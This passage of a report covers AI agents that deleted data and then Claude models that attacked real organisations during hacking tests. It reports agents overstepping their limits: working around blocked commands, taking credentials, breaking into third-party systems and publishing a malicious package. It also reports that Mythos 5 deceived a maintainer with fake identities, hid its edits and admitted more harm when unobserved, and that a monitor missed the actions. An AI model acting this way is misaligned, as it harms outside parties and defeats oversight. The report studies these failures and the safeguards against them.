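| None | Lost | Lost | Lost | What "unused" and "test" mean, and what fits |
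| Show the list first | Kept | Kept if the list names the owner | Lost | The same, until the engineer edits the list |
| Closed list by the engineer | Kept | Probably kept | Probably lost | Which database each entry refers to |
| No access to the live server | Kept | Lost | Lost | Everything on the test server |
| 30 days in the trash | Recoverable | Recoverable | Lost | Everything, until someone objects |

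#### Listing the items first

A preview needs enough information for the user to spot mistakes. A list of only the eight database names would probably not remind the engineer of her colleague, but adding each database's owner, size and last use might. To help her with *test-billing*, the preview would have to show who had connected in October. In a list of 200 emails, the agent could put the doubtful ones first, because few people will read to the end.

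Lemkin and Yue had both asked for a preview, but this relied on the agent to remember and follow the request, and in each case it did not. It is safer for separate software to hold every deletion until the user approves it, because the agent then cannot delete anything without approval, even if it loses the instruction.

#### A closed list in place of a description

Once the engineer has struck out two names, the agent should delete the remaining six and nothing else. It must not run its search again, because by Friday a ninth database might have gone 30 days without a connection. The list should also use permanent identifiers, since someone can reuse an old name for a new database.

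If an entry matches nothing, the agent should report it and move on, but Sol looked for substitutes. A deletion program that rejects any identifier not on the approved list would have stopped it, whatever Sol inferred about the user's wishes. The agent would then not decide which items belong on the list, but the engineer would have to do more of the work she had hoped to delegate.

#### Narrow permissions

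The engineer could give the agent an account that can read every database but delete only those on the test server. Hyrax recommends this kind of separation, and it would have protected Lemkin's live data even if the agent had ignored the freeze. But the agent could still delete any database on the test server, including *test-billing*.

Forbidding particular commands works less well. Hyrax describes a case in which a developer blocked the usual deletion command and the agent switched to two others. When the developer blocked those too, the agent overwrote the files with empty content.

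An agent that is denied access may also try to get around the restriction. OpenAI tested this with barriers such as "access denied" errors, mostly in low-stakes situations. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get past them in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In another internal case, a user asked Sol to keep a data job running. When the job could not read its files, Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to another machine without permission. Restricting an agent's account therefore gives little protection if the agent can find credentials for an account with more access.

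#### Reversible deletion

The agent could disable the databases and erase them only after a waiting period. It would still choose which ones to erase, but people would have time to correct it. The wait has to be longer than the longest normal gap between uses. With a 30-day wait, the agent would erase *test-billing* on 5 December, four weeks before the accountants noticed it was gone. A 120-day wait would let them get it back, but would use some extra storage.

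Not everything can be recovered this way. Replit's rollback discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint, so a user who restores lost data may lose newer work. Unsaved work, like that which may have disappeared from machine 6, often has no copy. If the agent can empty the trash or delete the backups, a single mistaken command could remove both the databases and the means of restoring them. Only a person should hold those permissions.

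## Claude models that attacked real companies during security tests

The agents in the last section destroyed things that belonged to their own users or the users' colleagues, but an agent that can reach the open internet may also harm people who have nothing to do with its task. In four incidents, Claude models that Anthropic was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the fourth on 9 September.

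All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and tell a model to break in and get it. Anthropic gave each model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a flag to find. It also told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left a connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

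The goal identified a specific target, one secret on one machine. But no prompt specified which systems were in scope or where a model could look. Someone who asks a helper to find a set of keys usually relies on the walls of the house to limit the search. Anthropic relied on the simulated network in the same way, but models could reach systems outside it.

### A company with the right name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It spent most of its session attacking the simulated company without success. It then searched for anything else that belonged to that company, and found a real company with a nearly identical name and a live web application. It attacked the application, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. Four runs of the exercise led to attacks on the same real company.

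Anthropic meant the simulated company, as Donnellan's speaker means a certain book, but the model accepted whatever fitted the name. Its reasoning described the website as real, with 433 real users. When researchers later paused the recorded run at various points and questioned the model, it said that the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had authorisation in 75%. Asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated real company.

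A one in four chance of breaking into a stranger's system should have been enough to stop the model, since the most it could gain was a flag in an exercise. When the researchers asked who had given it authorisation, the model admitted every time that it had none.

Anthropic tested what would have changed the model's behaviour by restarting it from a point in the recorded run, altering what it had just read, and measuring how often it went on to act against the company.

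| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

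More proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already believed it. Signs that the model lacked permission cut its activity by two thirds or stopped it, so a statement of scope might well have prevented this attack. The model could also have raised the question of scope itself, but it did so in only 1.5% of reruns. It found a system with the right name and never confirmed that its instructions referred to that system.

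### The machines next door

An unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5, lost its target halfway through a security test because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and reached the internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) working out whether this internet was real, and decided it was a sealed replica.

The model looked through roughly 9,000 targets for another way to the flag. It scanned the addresses around its lost machine and assumed the neighbouring machines were targets belonging to other competitors. They belonged to unrelated organisations, and the model broke into one of them. A nearby address was a poor proxy feature for being part of the exercise, because a hosting company can give neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers.

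An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made a similar choice in January. It accidentally cut off its own target, saw that the task was impossible and tried to abort it, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a third party's machine, assumed that it was part of the exercise, took control of it and read one person's private information. At one point it took a group of machines' identical start times as a sign that they belonged to the exercise. It considered the possibility that it was attacking an outsider in only 1% of its recorded reasoning steps.

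Both models had lost the only target they had been told to attack, and neither had a working way to stop. Anthropic reran the research model with a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and promised no penalty for using it. The model gave up within four turns in every rerun that started when it discovered its target was gone, but within ten turns in only 40% of the reruns that started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real. A similar option had also sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating on impossible programming tasks, but in Anthropic's reruns it worked much better before the model had begun looking for alternatives.

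The research model eventually noticed a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic took some encouragement from this, because the model was the newest of the three then under review. But in reruns from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which makes the original stop look more like luck. If the chance were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

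### A package for whoever installed it

Mythos 5 read in a document on the simulated network that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain software package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious one there and wait for the user to install it.

PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. Mythos 5's attack would reach anything that installed the package, and the model had picked none of these systems.

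One of the 15 then leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic's July report said that Claude had not directly targeted this company and did not know it existed. That is true of the package but not of the database, which the model chose to enter after it received the credentials.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to upload the package and uploading it, so it had plenty of time to reconsider. During that time it looked for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number, which few exercises would require.

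Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to the plan, adding signs that the internet was real, such as details from genuine security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the test network in about 45% of reruns, with or without the new evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and not a replica, reduced uploads by the original route to zero. Even then, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

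Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it was certain that its target was real, but it usually continued when it was unsure. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In all the cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions 7% of the time. If attacking a real system is 100 times as bad as missing a flag, even the lower estimate was reason to stop.

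### A faulty test or a faulty model?

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). The models had been wrongly told that they were offline, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was blaming both its operational security and the models.

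The September assessment focused mainly on two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also regretted having made strong claims in July about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said.

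The two readings are compatible. Anthropic still thinks that a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, and also that a better model would have stopped when the seal failed. The July explanation never fit Opus 4.7 well, because that model had identified the company as real.

The weaker evidence of bias in Mythos 5 comes from a comparison with fresh copies of the model. Researchers showed the copies each result that the original had seen during the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence about 1% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question that nobody had asked the original, and they saw each result without the earlier context, which included the false statement about the internet. The stronger evidence is that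 Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers, and that it admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in its training, but it regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other didn't get this training and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version because staff found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. In a later experiment, a version with more of the obstacle training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

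Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which built the models and used language models to classify much of the data. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate, more limited study that relied solely on an internal company report from August. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

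### What a written scope could have prevented

Companies pay people to break into their systems, a service called penetration testing. Before a test, the client and tester normally agree in writing which addresses and applications the tester may attack, by what methods and on which dates, and whom to call if something goes wrong. A careful tester who finds an unlisted system leaves it alone until the client confirms that it may be tested. Testers have a strong legal reason to wait, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, and a client cannot give permission for somebody else's systems.

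Under such an agreement, anything not on the list is forbidden. The Claude models instead treated being able to reach a system as evidence that they were allowed to attack it.

How the client words the list matters too. If the list had said "the company's systems", Opus 4.7 could still have made the same mistake, because it went by the company's name. A list of addresses would have excluded the real company. A scope that covered "the target's network" might have included the research model's neighbours. For Mythos 5, no list of targets would have been enough, because it did not choose who installed its package. The agreement would also have had to forbid publishing anything outside the test network.

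It is less certain that the models would have obeyed. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. The other two models tested showed the same pattern.

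If the opening prompt had stated a scope, Mythos 5 would have read it dozens of actions before settling on its plan and well over a thousand before publishing the package. The reminders, however, had to make the model change course after it had started. An instruction in the opening prompt might have kept it from starting, and Anthropic thought in July that a clear one probably would have.

Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers of its less restricted models to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in and out of scope. It wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A model that has been told it is offline and then finds a connection may conclude that the connection is fake, whereas an instruction to stay off the internet still applies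 if the model finds a way onto it.

Testers should also check that the task can be solved, and run a monitor that is given the test's scope and ends any run that leaves it. Nobody was confirming the models' choices during the four incidents. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own account of its target can repeat the agent's mistake. When Anthropic later ran an existing monitor on the records, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated everything as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

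### The same temptation in a simulation

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions of them. In one, a model could get the flag only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another set of tests gave models ordinary technical work, such as software and data engineering, that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in.

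| Model | Severely harmful action in the flag exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

This exercise had a stated scope, so Mythos 5's 82% is the best evidence that the lack of one was not its main problem. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models, did far better. But in the flag exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than one step in a steady improvement. A rate of about 20% is not reassuring either, because Opus 4.7, which scored 22%, had already attacked the same real company in four runs.

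The rates depend heavily on the set-up. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised them. The models also did severe harm only when they had concluded, correctly in these tests, that at least part of the situation was fake. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 believed that the computers were real but that the people were bots or actors.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. The sandbox results give some reason for caution, because those tasks were not about security. But the tests were designed so that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary, and it is unclear how often real work requires this.

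### When the internet was on deliberately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in late July. Its researchers ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

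AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools, so a false claim about being offline cannot explain what happened. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the connection against people, which may have contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But in others, an agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

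In the worst case, Mythos 5 chose a public software project that had no part in the exercise and tried to add malicious code to it. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless, whereas Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. The maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test, refused the code and was the only person to check the agent's choice before it took effect.

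AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent results. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model states in its reasoning that it is in a simulation.

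Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests. But the two organisations explain the better conduct of newer models differently, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are better training and a greater awareness of being tested. These are hard to separate in a simulation, because a model that recognises the simulation may decide that its actions there don't matter, or that it is being graded.
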